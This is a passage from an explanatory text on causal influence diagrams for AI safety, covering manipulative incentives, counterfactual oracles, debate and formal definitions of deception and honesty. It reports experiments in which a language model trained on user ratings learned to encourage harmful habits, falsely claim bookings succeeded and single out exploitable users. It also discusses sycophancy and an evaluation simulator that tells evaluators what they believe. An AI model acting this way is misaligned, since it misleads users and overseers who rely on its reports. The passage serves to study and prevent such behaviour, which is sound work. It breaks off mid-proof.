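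According to Carey's thesis, the approach has made safety problems more precise but has only partly succeeded in helping people design safe AI, with few practical experiments so far. Carey describes the search for a complete test with several decisions as "at least mildly relevant" to causal work on AI safety. Carey recommends that researchers start from a safety problem and use the tests where they help, instead of developing more tests and then looking for uses. For instance, someone who wants an AI system to explain its decisions could use response incentives to identify the observations that would change a best decision. They would still have to find out how much each observation matters and whether the system can report its reasons.

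## Finding what a system has reason to influence

The grade predictor had no effect on anyone's grades. A content recommender is different, because the posts it shows can change how users feel, and their feelings affect whether they click. If clicks are its score, it may have reason to influence its users as well as to learn about them. Everitt and colleagues analyse a recommender of this kind. A simplified version of their diagram, with the parents on the left, is:

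```
earlier opinions          --->  profile
profile                   ....> [post]
earlier opinions, post    --->  mood
post, mood                --->  {click}
```

The profile is the site's estimate of the user's earlier opinions. The designers want posts that suit those opinions, but they don't want the system to stir people up for the sake of clicks. Suppose that, for users with one particular profile, the system has to choose between a neutral post and a polarising one:

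| | Neutral post | Polarising post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user ends up agitated | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a click from a calm user | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Chance of a click from an agitated user | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The neutral post gets 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.21 clicks on average, and the polarising post gets 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.30, so the best policy is to show the polarising post.

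### What is worth controlling, and what the system can reach

The value of control of a variable X is how much better the system could score if it could set X as it liked. It is positive when

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π,g} E_π[U_g],

where U is the total utility and U_g is the utility after a new function g, chosen by the system, replaces the old function for X. If the recommender could set the mood, it would make every user agitated and show the polarising post, which would get 0.40 clicks. The value of control of the mood is therefore 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10.

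X passes the path test if the minimal reduction, which leaves out the links from inputs the best policy can ignore, contains a directed path from X to a utility node. The path may run through the decision, in which case control of X improves the system's information. Everitt and colleagues illustrated this in 2019 with their calorie recommender. Better firmware in the fitness tracker would make the step count more accurate and so lead to better recommendations. But improving an estimate of walking distance computed from the same step count would not help, because the best policy ignores that estimate.

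In the content recommender, all four variables other than the decision have a path to the score. These include the opinions users held before the system chose a post, which it can't change. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) describes the same problem in chess. A program would always score better if it could make its opponent resign at once, so the resignation has value of control even if no move would bring it about.

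They therefore defined a narrower concept, now called an instrumental control incentive, which covers only what the decision can affect. Let X_d be the value that X would have if the system made decision d. X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every best policy π*, there are observed inputs pa and a decision d for which

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa].

On the left, the system makes its usual decision, but X takes the value it would have had under d. For the recommender, this means showing the polarising post to users who have the moods they would have had after seeing the neutral one. The expected clicks are then 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.175 instead of 0.30, so the mood has an instrumental control incentive.

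A graph allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, which is simpler to check than the definition. Mood and click pass this test, but the earlier opinions and the profile fail because no directed path leads from the post to them. Everitt and colleagues prove that this test and the one for value of control are sound and complete for diagrams with one decision.

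Value of control, the broader concept, is still useful when the diagram may be missing an arrow. Everitt and colleagues mention that a certain sequence of moves in a Super Mario game makes the console run arbitrary code. A designer who had drawn the score counter as beyond the player's influence would have found that it had value of control but no instrumental control incentive. Such variables need protection in case a system finds a way to influence them that the modeller overlooked.

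An instrumental control incentive requires only that the two scores differ, so a system can have one without gaining from its effect on X. If calm users clicked on the polarising post with chance 0.40 and agitated users with chance 0.30, that post would still be the better choice, with 0.34 expected clicks, but the agitation it caused would now lower expected clicks by 0.05.

The incentive is also weaker than an intention as Ward and colleagues define it. With the original numbers, if 60 per cent of users were going to be agitated whatever they saw, the polarising post would still score higher, by 0.30 to 0.26. Guaranteeing the agitation would not change which post is chosen, so by their test the agitation is not, on its own, the reason for the choice. But both concepts require the same kind of path, so if a graph has no such path, neither is possible.

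Neither concept covers side effects. If the polarising post also starts arguments at home, and these don't affect clicks, the system has no instrumental control incentive over them, even though every optimal policy causes them.

### Taking the unwanted path out of the score

The site can change what it rewards, even though it can't stop posts from affecting people's moods. It could score each post as if the user's mood were the one the neutral post would produce. The polarising post would then score 0.175 and the neutral post would still score 0.21, so the site would choose the neutral post instead.

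Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this idea to systems that act many times. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Users' political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical for a designer to decide which beliefs users ought to have. Their method works as follows:

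1. Divide the state of the world into a delicate part Z and the rest, S. A recommender's designers might put opinions in Z and loyalty to the site in S, because they don't mind if the system builds loyalty through good service.
2. Remove the arrows into later values of Z from the system's actions and from S.
3. Choose a default action ā and work out Z_ā, the values that Z would take if the system chose ā.
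4. Score each possible action a by the utility it would bring if Z took the values Z_ā.

After step 2, no directed path leads from the action to Z, so a system that is optimal for the new score has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

The system can still respond to the delicate part. In one test environment, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An agent trained in the ordinary way pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under the new score, which holds the person's position fixed, pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. It still takes the short way if the person ends up in the river by accident. A simple penalty for pushing would also work here, but the method is for cases where designers can't say what to penalise.

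The difficult step is estimating Z_ā. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy default policy, using a rule for how Z usually develops, or assuming Z stays as it is. In each case, the estimate must not depend on the action under evaluation, because that dependence would bring back the incentive.

The choice of default can decide the result. If a share q of users is agitated under the default, the neutral post scores 0.20 + 0.10q and the polarising post scores 0.15 + 0.25q, so the polarising post wins whenever q is above one third. If the designers took current moods as the default, a site whose past recommendations had left 40 per cent of its users agitated would therefore keep showing the polarising post.

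If the site chooses only one post, it could calculate the new score from measured moods and click rates, provided no omitted factor affects both. Over several steps, experiments are no longer enough. Suppose a good post makes someone visit the site more often. More visits bring more clicks, which the designers want to reward, but also more exposure to content that changes opinions, which they want to leave out. The score would have to treat the same person as visiting more often when clicking and at the default rate when forming opinions. No experiment can make a person do both, so the designers need a simulation or further assumptions about how people would have behaved.

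Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommender system that David Krueger and colleagues had built. Its users become more interested in whatever they see, and every ten steps copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful. When recommenders were scored as if users' preferences had their default values, the users' actual preferences drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. All three ways of estimating the default had similar effects. Preferences still drifted, but they also did so under completely random recommendations.

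Removing an incentive to influence something therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will leave it alone. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, that is, if influence without a motive is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues say that a single bad case can disprove stability, but that proving it is an open problem. They add that stability would fail systematically if the content users find most interesting also happened to radicalise them, because a recommender that only tries to interest users would still radicalise them. Carey and colleagues add that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable can stand in for it. For example, if agitated users stay on the site longer, a reward for time spent there could lead to much the same choice of posts.

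*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences compared with a baseline policy, whatever the reason for the shift. If the baseline is the neutral post and the limit on extra agitation is 0.2, the recommender could show the polarising post at most 40 per cent of the time. Such a limit covers side effects, but it allows deliberate manipulation up to the limit, and someone still has to choose the baseline.

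Another method shortens the time over which a system can benefit from its influence. *MONA* (2025) describes training in which each action earns only an immediate reward and the approval of an overseer, who can consider long-term consequences. The paper uses the path test to show that an ordinary reinforcement-learning system has an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward. A system trained with MONA has one only on the state its action leads to and on the two rewards for that step. MONA training would not solve the recommender's problem if clicks remained the immediate reward, because the polarising post changes the mood and earns the click in a single step.

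### Forecasts that make themselves true

A question-answering system can affect the world only through its answers, but people act on answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* gives the example of a system that forecasts share prices, and whose score depends on prices formed after traders have read the forecast:

```
question             ....> [forecast]
market, forecast     --->  price
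forecast, price      --->  {accuracy}
```

If a trusted system predicts that a share will be worthless in a week, investors may abandon the company and bankrupt it, and the system then receives the maximum score for accuracy. Unlike the spam filter's verdict, the forecast can change the correct answer. The path forecast → price → accuracy therefore gives the system an instrumental control incentive on the price.

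A more harmful forecast can get a better accuracy score. Suppose the system loses points equal to the square of its error, and the share price will end up at 90 or 110 with equal probability unless the forecast affects it. The best honest forecast is 100, which loses 100 points. A forecast of zero loses no points if it is certain to bankrupt the company, because the price then falls to zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, simulated a milder effect with 26 invented companies. A company that would make a profit of b without a forecast makes 0.7b + 0.6o if a forecast of o is published. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A system scored on its published forecasts could eliminate its error by forecasting 1.75b. For this company, a forecast of 10.5 would produce a profit of 10.5.

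Their remedy is the counterfactual oracle, a system that earns its score only when nobody reads its answer. After the system has answered, a random draw decides what happens next:

- Usually, people read the answer and the system gets a reward of zero, whether or not the answer is right.
- Occasionally, the software hides the answer from everyone. An automatic judge waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.

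The reward is R = I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the software hides the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity being forecast, o is the answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². This rule rewards forecasting the average outcome, so the best answer is E[F | E], the average outcome when nobody has seen the answer.

In the simulation, a small neural network learned only from the hidden cases, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its published forecasts stayed wrong, as they should. In the company example, a fully trained network forecasts a profit of 6, but the actual profit is 7.8 after people read the forecast.

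Everitt and colleagues draw a separate diagram for each case. When people read the answer, no arrows lead to the reward. When the answer is hidden, no arrow leads from the answer to the world. A single diagram would contain both sets of arrows, so the path test would wrongly indicate an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world. Another solution is a twin diagram, which has one node for the actual world and another for the world in which nobody reads the answer. Only the second node affects the reward.

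The counterfactual oracle is easier to build than a path-specific score for a recommender, because a judge can compare a forecast with the outcome without showing the forecast to anyone. The oracle's designers can therefore run the default now and then and record the result. A recommender site must show a user a post to find out whether they would click on it, so it has to estimate what would have happened under the default.

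The price is that some answers go to waste, and they are the only ones the system learns from. If the software hides one answer in 100, it takes about 50,000 questions to collect 500 training examples. Armstrong and O'Rourke give further conditions:

- The judge must be able to find out the right answer in the hidden cases. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone will try the treatment when the answer is hidden.
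- Users must not put the same question to a second oracle after the first answer has been hidden. Otherwise, the first would be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.
- The judge itself must be beyond the system's influence.

The system also shouldn't be able to tell in advance that people will read a particular answer. In that case, it would earn zero for any answer, so an optimal policy could write anything.

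Users have to remember that the answer describes a world in which nobody reads it. This can be an advantage when they ask about future risks, because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out, they want forecasts that help them prevent what is predicted. If an oracle predicts an accident at a factory and the owners prevent it, an ordinary accuracy score would penalise the oracle for the warning, but the counterfactual oracle's score would not. The paper also proposes a version that hides answers only in the model the system uses for planning. No real answers have to be hidden, but the result then depends on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads them.

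### Manipulation learned from user feedback

A best policy uses any path that raises its score, but training may not find the path. The most direct experiments on this question are by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and trained it to please simulated users. In each round, the model replied to users played by another language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers used the top sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings:

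- In therapy conversations, users wanted approval for habits such as gambling or theft. The model learned to encourage them, and sometimes explained how to avoid being caught.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of making it.
- In advice conversations, users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. In the simulation they then had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings.
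- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

Williams and colleagues report that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The advice setting matches the recommender's diagram most closely, because the reply changed what the user did, which changed the later ratings. In the booking setting, the path ran through the user's belief about the booking. The therapy and political results are weaker evidence of an incentive to change people, because the model could please users without changing them. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering", which they reserve for deeper and more lasting changes in users.

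They also varied how many therapy users would reward harmful replies. Even when only 2 per cent did so, the model learned to recognise these users from their profiles and behaved properly with the rest. The profiles described them as gullible, but the model didn't need this detail. When the profiles differed only in a liking for red or for blue, it learned to use that instead. In another version the opening messages were identical, so the model could tell users apart only as the conversation went on. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with users who would reward them and in 20 per cent of the others. We would expect this combination from the path tests, because the rating gives the model reason to influence some users, and anything that identifies those users becomes a useful input.

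Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter had blocked one way of avoiding bad ratings, but users still gave them to replies that admitted the error.

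Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often missed the problem. When only 2 per cent of therapy users rewarded harmful replies, the trained model scored the same as the original on these tests and on a test for toxic language. Training on safety examples improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour.

Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model. But the users were simulated, and the researchers built the exploitable feedback into the simulation. The experiments therefore show that a simple training method can find such paths, even rare ones, but not how common the paths are among real users. The model was scored on conversations in which it replied only once or twice. Training with longer conversations was unstable and did not make the behaviour significantly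 worse. Manipulation evidently did not require planning far ahead, so restricting the model to immediate rewards would not have prevented it.

Evidence from 2026 covers real people and commercial chatbots, but only parts of the path. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a study in *Science* in which Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues found that 11 language models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model reduced people's willingness to apologise or resolve a conflict by up to 28 per cent. Participants still preferred the flattering models. According to KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), 800 of the participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives.

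These experiments support arrows from a chatbot's reply to the user's attitude and to the user's opinion of the chatbot. They don't show that the changed attitude leads to better ratings, or that training made the models flattering for that reason. People may give better ratings simply because they enjoy hearing that they were right. In that case the reluctance to apologise is a side effect, and a path-specific score that held it fixed would leave the flattery in place.

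*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) shows mathematically that flattery can mislead even a perfectly rational user. The paper models a chatbot that chooses its replies to confirm what the user already believes. A user who suspects this can still become more and more confident in a false belief if the chatbot seems informative some of the time. If the chatbot flatters too much, such a user soon notices and stops trusting it. The paper assumes the chatbot's aim, so the result shows how flattery affects beliefs but not whether training produces flattery.

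*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) finds that chatbots are more sycophantic when a message has emotional context. It raises the concern that systems strategically adjust their replies to users' emotions to keep users engaged. The finding shows that emotional context affects the output, but a model could also have learned this habit from human writing, in which people often comfort someone who is upset.

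Evidence from recommenders is also hard to interpret because a lasting rise in clicks could mean that the system has learned more about its users, rather than that it has changed them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) considers a temporary campaign that shows users more of a certain kind of content. The effect can outlast the campaign if the recommender learns from how users responded. It may have underestimated their interest in that content before, and rarely shown them anything that would have corrected the mistake.

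*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a loop that might connect the separate findings. In this loop, agreeable replies encourage someone to return and reveal more, and the system then uses what it learns to steer them towards a hidden objective. The paper presents the loop as a mechanism to test, and says the studies it cites do not establish all of it.

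## Adding the human evaluator: debate, honesty and facts no one can check

In the booking experiment, the model gained by lying because its simulated users could not check what it told them. Any score that comes from people has this weakness, because it depends on what they believe, and the facts affect it only as far as people can find them out.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give an example that shows how to draw this. A system reads a piece of code and labels it "correct" or "faulty". An engineer gives a verdict on the same code, and the system scores a point if its label matches the verdict. In simplified form, with the parents on the left, the diagram is:

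```
code              --->  correctness
code              ....> [label]
correctness       --->  verdict
label, verdict    --->  {score}
```

This version assumes the engineer can find out whether the code works. If the engineer only reads the code, the third line becomes `code ---> verdict`, and the diagram no longer has a path from correctness to the score.

Suppose that out of every 100 pieces of code, 60 work, 30 have obvious faults and 10 have faults that the engineer always overlooks. A system that labels every piece correctly scores 90 points, while one that predicts the engineer's verdicts scores 100. If the engineer instead misjudged a random 10 pieces in every 100, no system could predict which ones, and labelling every piece correctly would be the best policy. The system therefore gains from giving wrong labels only if it can predict the engineer's mistakes from its input.

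The spam filter's diagram had an arrow directly from the true message type to the score. If people label the training messages, the diagram should have a node for their labels between the two.

### When the evaluator also makes decisions

So far the verdict has been a chance node, which treats the engineer's behaviour as fixed. But suppose the engineer sees the system's label before giving a verdict. An engineer who learned that the system passes code with hidden faults would probably check code labelled correct more carefully. By the test Kenton and colleagues use to identify agents, the verdict is then a decision. It needs its own utility node, with arrows from correctness and verdict, because the engineer wants the verdict to be right.

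Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams can model several agents. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds causality with the structural causal game, which extends the structural causal influence model to several agents, each with its own policy. The paper calls the full set of policies a policy profile.

With several agents, there is usually no single best policy, because what is best for one depends on what the others do. The usual replacement is a Nash equilibrium, a policy profile in which no agent could do better by changing its own policy alone. If π^i is agent i's policy, π^{−i} the policies of all the others and U^i the agent's total utility, the condition is

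E_(π^i, π^{−i})[U^i] ≥ E_(π̂^i, π^{−i})[U^i] for every agent i and every alternative policy π̂^i.

At least one equilibrium exists if agents may choose at random and never forget what they knew or did at their own earlier decisions. There may be several, as an example from Hammond and colleagues shows. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university, and a firm then decides whether to offer a job. The firm sees the worker's education but not their temperament:

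```
temperament                      ....> [education]
education                        ....> [offer]
temperament, education, offer    --->  {worker's score}
temperament, offer               --->  {firm's score}
```

A job is worth 5 points to the worker. A hard-working person loses 1 point by going to university, and a lazy one loses 2. The firm gains 3 points by hiring a hard worker, and loses 2 by hiring a lazy one or 1 by turning a hard worker away. Suppose half of all workers are lazy. In one equilibrium, everyone goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. Hard-working people get 4 points and lazy ones get 3, and either would get 0 by not going. In another, nobody goes, and the firm hires people without a degree but would reject a graduate. Since it never meets a graduate, it loses nothing by having this policy. In both equilibria, education carries no information about temperament,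 although the graph contains an open path between them.

An intervention can therefore have different effects in different equilibria. If someone secretly sends a worker to university, the worker averages 3.5 points in the first equilibrium and −1.5 in the second. The effect also depends on whether the other agents know about the intervention. If a public lottery sends half of all workers to university, the firm can adjust its policy before it hires anyone. Its best policy is then to hire everybody, and workers average 4.25 points. Similarly, someone who secretly adds altered answers to the ones an evaluator is judging can measure how the evaluator's current habits respond, but not how those habits would change if the evaluator learned that the system had changed.

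Some equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) describes a game in which a defender can commit to retaliation and an adversary sees this before deciding whether to attack. In one Nash equilibrium, the adversary's strategy is to attack whether or not the defender commits, so the defender doesn't commit. But the adversary would lose 1,000 points by attacking a committed defender and only 1 by holding back. Subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept, excludes such equilibria by requiring sensible choices even in situations that never arise.

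A diagram that includes a decision node for the human must still specify what the system is scored on. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* includes a diagram of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a system act in the same environment and share one score. An arrow runs directly from the human's preferences to that score, whereas in reward modelling the preferences affect the score only through people's feedback. With the direct arrow, the system gains nothing by misleading the human about what they want. However, the system never observes this score, so it may remain unsure how well it did even at the end.

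### Debate

Evaluators can sometimes check an answer only when it is too late. If someone asks a system for the best way to solve climate change, they could follow the advice for 100 years and see whether it worked, but this would be far too slow for training, and bad advice could do great damage. A counterfactual oracle would have the same problem, because it is also scored against an outcome.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested training two systems to debate such questions. Each proposes an answer and argues that it is better than the other's, and the system that convinces the user gets the reward. With one round of arguments, the diagram looks like this:

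```
question                              ....> [proposal 1], [proposal 2]
question, proposals                   ....> [argument 1], [argument 2]
question, proposals, arguments        --->  judgement
judgement                             --->  {reward 1}, {reward 2}
```

The diagram has no node for the right answer. If the modeller adds one, it has no arrow to either reward and can affect the judgement only through what the systems know and choose to mention, or through what the user already knows. Every statement has a directed path through the judgement to the speaker's reward, so both systems have an instrumental control incentive on the user's judgement. The design relies on this incentive, since each system also has reason to expose the other's mistakes.

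Whether that is enough depends on something the graph doesn't contain, the probability p that the user picks the right answer when the two systems defend different answers. Suppose each system can defend either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, and each wins half the time if they defend the same answer. With p = 0.7, a system does better by defending the right answer whatever its opponent does. It wins 50 per cent of the time instead of 30 against an opponent that defends the right answer, and 70 per cent instead of 50 against one that defends the wrong answer. With p = 0.4, the wrong answer is always the better choice, so both systems defend it and neither points out the error.

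*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* accepts that the winning answer may be wrong, but argues that debate gives the user a powerful way to find flaws in it. In the example, this is the claim that p is above one half.

Treating the user as an agent who wants to pick the right answer adds other equilibria. In one, the systems' arguments carry no information, and the user ignores them and tosses a coin. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the user gains nothing by listening, and the systems gain nothing by making informative arguments that the user would ignore. The existence of a good equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that training will reach it.

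### Supervised amplification

Iterated distillation and amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, breaks a hard question into easier ones. Existing systems answer these, and a user combines their answers into a guess at the answer to the original question. A more powerful system then learns to answer the original question directly, with the user's guess in place of the correct answer. If the existing systems count as fixed, the diagram for the new one is:

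```
question                             --->  simpler questions
simpler questions                    --->  simpler answers
question, simpler answers            --->  approximate answer
question                             ....> [new answer]
approximate answer, new answer       --->  {score}
```

After training, the new system can answer the simpler questions for a still more powerful one, and the process repeats.

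In ordinary supervised learning, an arrow runs from the correct answer to the score. Here the arrow runs from the approximate answer instead, so the truth affects the score only to the extent that the simpler answers reflect it. Unlike a statement in a debate, the new answer has no path to the user's opinion. The system gains nothing in this round by being persuasive, because it can't change the approximate answer it is scored against.

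It does gain by reproducing errors in the target. Suppose someone asks whether a long contract lets a supplier raise prices, and the existing systems check it section by section but always skip the footnotes. If the clause is in a footnote, their approximate answer is "no". A more capable system that has read the footnote still scores best by answering "no", and it will pass the error on when it helps train its successor.

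Random errors in simpler answers add up. If the user needs ten such answers and each is independently right 98 per cent of the time, all ten are right only about 82 per cent of the time. A system trained on many such questions can still learn to give the right answers, because it cannot predict which training targets are wrong.

### A definition of deception

A system that answers "no" because its evaluators overlooked a footnote gives a false answer, but has it deceived anyone? Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception for structural causal games in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

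1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Roughly as described earlier, S intends T's decision if S would have been content with another policy had that decision been guaranteed. Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed φ to be false.

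The example is a war game whose graph has the same shape as the job market's. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its own strength and either defends its position or retreats. A target sees this action, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one. The signaller gets 2 points if it is not attacked, plus 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

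In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points this way, whereas retreating would bring an attack and leave it with 1. When the signaller is weak, all three conditions hold:

- If the target were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points. It defends in order to prevent the attack, so it intends the target's decision.
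- The target holds back, just as it would if it had observed a strong signaller, and it would have attacked if it had observed a weak one. It therefore believes, falsely, that the signaller is strong.
- The signaller has observed that it is weak, so it does not believe that it is strong.

Under honest signalling, where a weak signaller retreats, the signaller averages 2.8 points and the target averages 1. The deception raises the signaller's average to 2.9 and lowers the target's to 0.9.

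The third condition requires only that S lack the belief, not that S believe the opposite. This matters because the signaller defends whatever its type, so an observer who sees only its actions can't tell what it believes about its strength. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) point out in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that a belief can't be identified from behaviour if the agent responds the same way whether the proposition is true or false. A system that says whatever pleases its evaluators, regardless of the facts, can also meet the third condition.

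The definition doesn't require a lie, or even a statement. Starace and colleagues report that a game character built to deceive players used misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8 per cent of the time. Mostly it framed true statements in a misleading way, which a fact-checker would not catch. Because the character was designed to deceive, the figure doesn't show how often other systems do so.

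Two features of a graph can rule out deception. By the path test for intention, S can intend T's decision only if a directed path runs from S's decision through T's to S's utility. T also can't be deceived about something it observes, because an agent has no false beliefs about its own observations. In the amplification diagram, the new answer has no path through the user's judgement to the score, so by the definition the system is not deceiving the user during that training step, even when it knowingly repeats the footnote error. The system is still being dishonest, and a modeller who looks only for deception will miss this failure.

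*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, does not require intention. It counts as deception any signal that leads a receiver to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system. A signaller might defend out of habit, and would do so even if no attack were possible. When the signaller is weak, defending misleads the target and benefits the signaller, so the survey's definition applies, but the 2023 definition does not. The survey's definition is easier to apply to a log of conversations, though the 2023 definition is a better guide to what the system would do if circumstances changed.

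According to Causal Incentives, *Honesty Is the Best Policy* illustrates its definition with experiments on reinforcement-learning agents and language models. Applying the definition to a language model means testing each condition by changing what the model is told. In conversations with GPT-4, Ward and colleagues guaranteed an outcome and checked whether the model's answer changed, but this tests only the intention. To test the third condition, an experimenter might tell a booking assistant that the booking has failed and compare its behaviour before and after. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that such results are hard to interpret because a change in context easily alters a language model's beliefs, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Telling the assistant that the booking has failed may therefore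 create the belief that the test is meant to detect.

### Training a system not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues compared two remedies in small games. One was the path-specific method of Farquhar and colleagues, which here removes the arrow from the signaller's action to the target's action during training. In the war game, the signaller then learned the honest policy because it could no longer gain by influencing the target.

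This remedy failed in the other game. A speaker sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a message to a listener, who bets on the number. The speaker usually earns points when the bet is right, but one time in ten it earns more if the listener bets on the next number up, counting 0 as the number after 2. The highest-scoring policy is to report the truth nine times in ten and mislead the listener otherwise. With the arrow removed, the speaker couldn't affect its score, so it learned neither to inform the listener nor to deceive it.

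The alternative, called shielding, leaves the arrow in place. Whenever training finds a better policy, a program checks all three conditions in every possible situation and rejects the policy if it is deceptive. This produced the best honest policy in both games. The method needs a safe policy to start from and a world small enough to check exhaustively. It also requires knowing whether the proposition is true in each situation. Sahbane and colleagues could supply that information because they had written the games, but evaluators of a more knowledgeable system often can't.

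### The weather reporter

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge: how to train a capable system so that it honestly reports what it believes, including about things its developers can't check. Friedl and colleagues restate the problem with causal influence diagrams. Their main example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed:

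```
sunshine                        --->  measurements
question, measurements          ....> [answer]
question, measurements, answer  --->  {score}
```

If the question is about the temperature, the developers can compare the answer with the report and give a point if it is right. Nobody measured the sunshine, so the developers can't check an answer about it, and the diagram has no arrow from the sunshine to the score. The system may still be able to guess the sunshine, because it influences the measurements.

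Several terms need exact definitions:

- A variable is observable for an agent if it has an information link into the agent's decision, and otherwise latent, as before. The same variable can be latent for one agent and observable for another. Neptune was latent for every astronomer until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In the elicitation problem, "latent" means latent for whoever asks the questions.
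- An agent is robustly capable if it follows an optimal policy under every change in the environment's probabilities. If the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", a robustly capable weather reporter that is scored on the actual wind and learns of the fault will stop relying on the gauge.
- An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable.
- An answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable.

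The last definition uses two models. ℳ* is the true causal model of the environment, and ℳ^A is the model that represents the agent's beliefs. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if

Pr_{ℳ^A}(Y = y | pa^D) ≥ Pr_{ℳ^A}(Y = ŷ | pa^D) for every possible value ŷ,

where pa^D stands for what the agent observes.

An honest answer can be false because the person giving it lacks information or has a mistaken model of the world. An honest football referee who relies on linesmen will sometimes make a wrong offside call because the linesmen were wrong. Another honest referee has perfect linesmen but mistakenly believes that someone has bribed them, and so overrules a correct report.

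Without these two causes of error, honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl and colleagues prove this for agents whose observations determine the answer and whose scores are close enough to the best possible under every change. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem that robust agents learn causal models. The closer an agent's score is to the best possible, the smaller the error in its beliefs. Once that error is small enough, the agent assigns more than half the probability to the true answer, which makes that answer its best guess.

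Friedl and colleagues show why rewarding true answers in cases that people can check may not make a system honest in the rest. Such a reward seems like an easy solution because even a system that sometimes guesses wrong maximises its expected score by giving its honest best guess.

### Why perfect feedback is not enough

The diagram now includes a node for the evaluator, who forms a best guess about the right answer. The system gets a point if its answer matches that guess. An evaluation simulator is a system that always gives the answer the evaluator would believe. Christiano and colleagues called it a human simulator, but the evaluator may also be a machine.

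The evaluator may make mistakes in training that the system could learn to predict, like the engineer who always overlooks certain faults. Friedl and colleagues prove that in this case every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because the evaluator's wrong answer earns the point instead of the honest one.

The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In the paper's summary, no training strategy that relies on feedback about behaviour alone can produce an honest agent with certainty, even if the feedback in training is perfect. Suppose the engineer judges only simple code during training, and judges all of it correctly. After training, users submit code with well-hidden faults:

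| | Simple code | Code with hidden faults |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's verdict | right | "correct" |
| Honest system | right | "faulty" |
| Evaluation simulator | right | "correct" |

The proof generalises this table:

1. Let U be a score that rewards the best guess about the truth, and let Ũ be a score that rewards agreement with the evaluator.
2. In training, the best guess about the truth is always the same as the best guess about the evaluator's opinion. U and Ũ therefore have the same optimal policies there.
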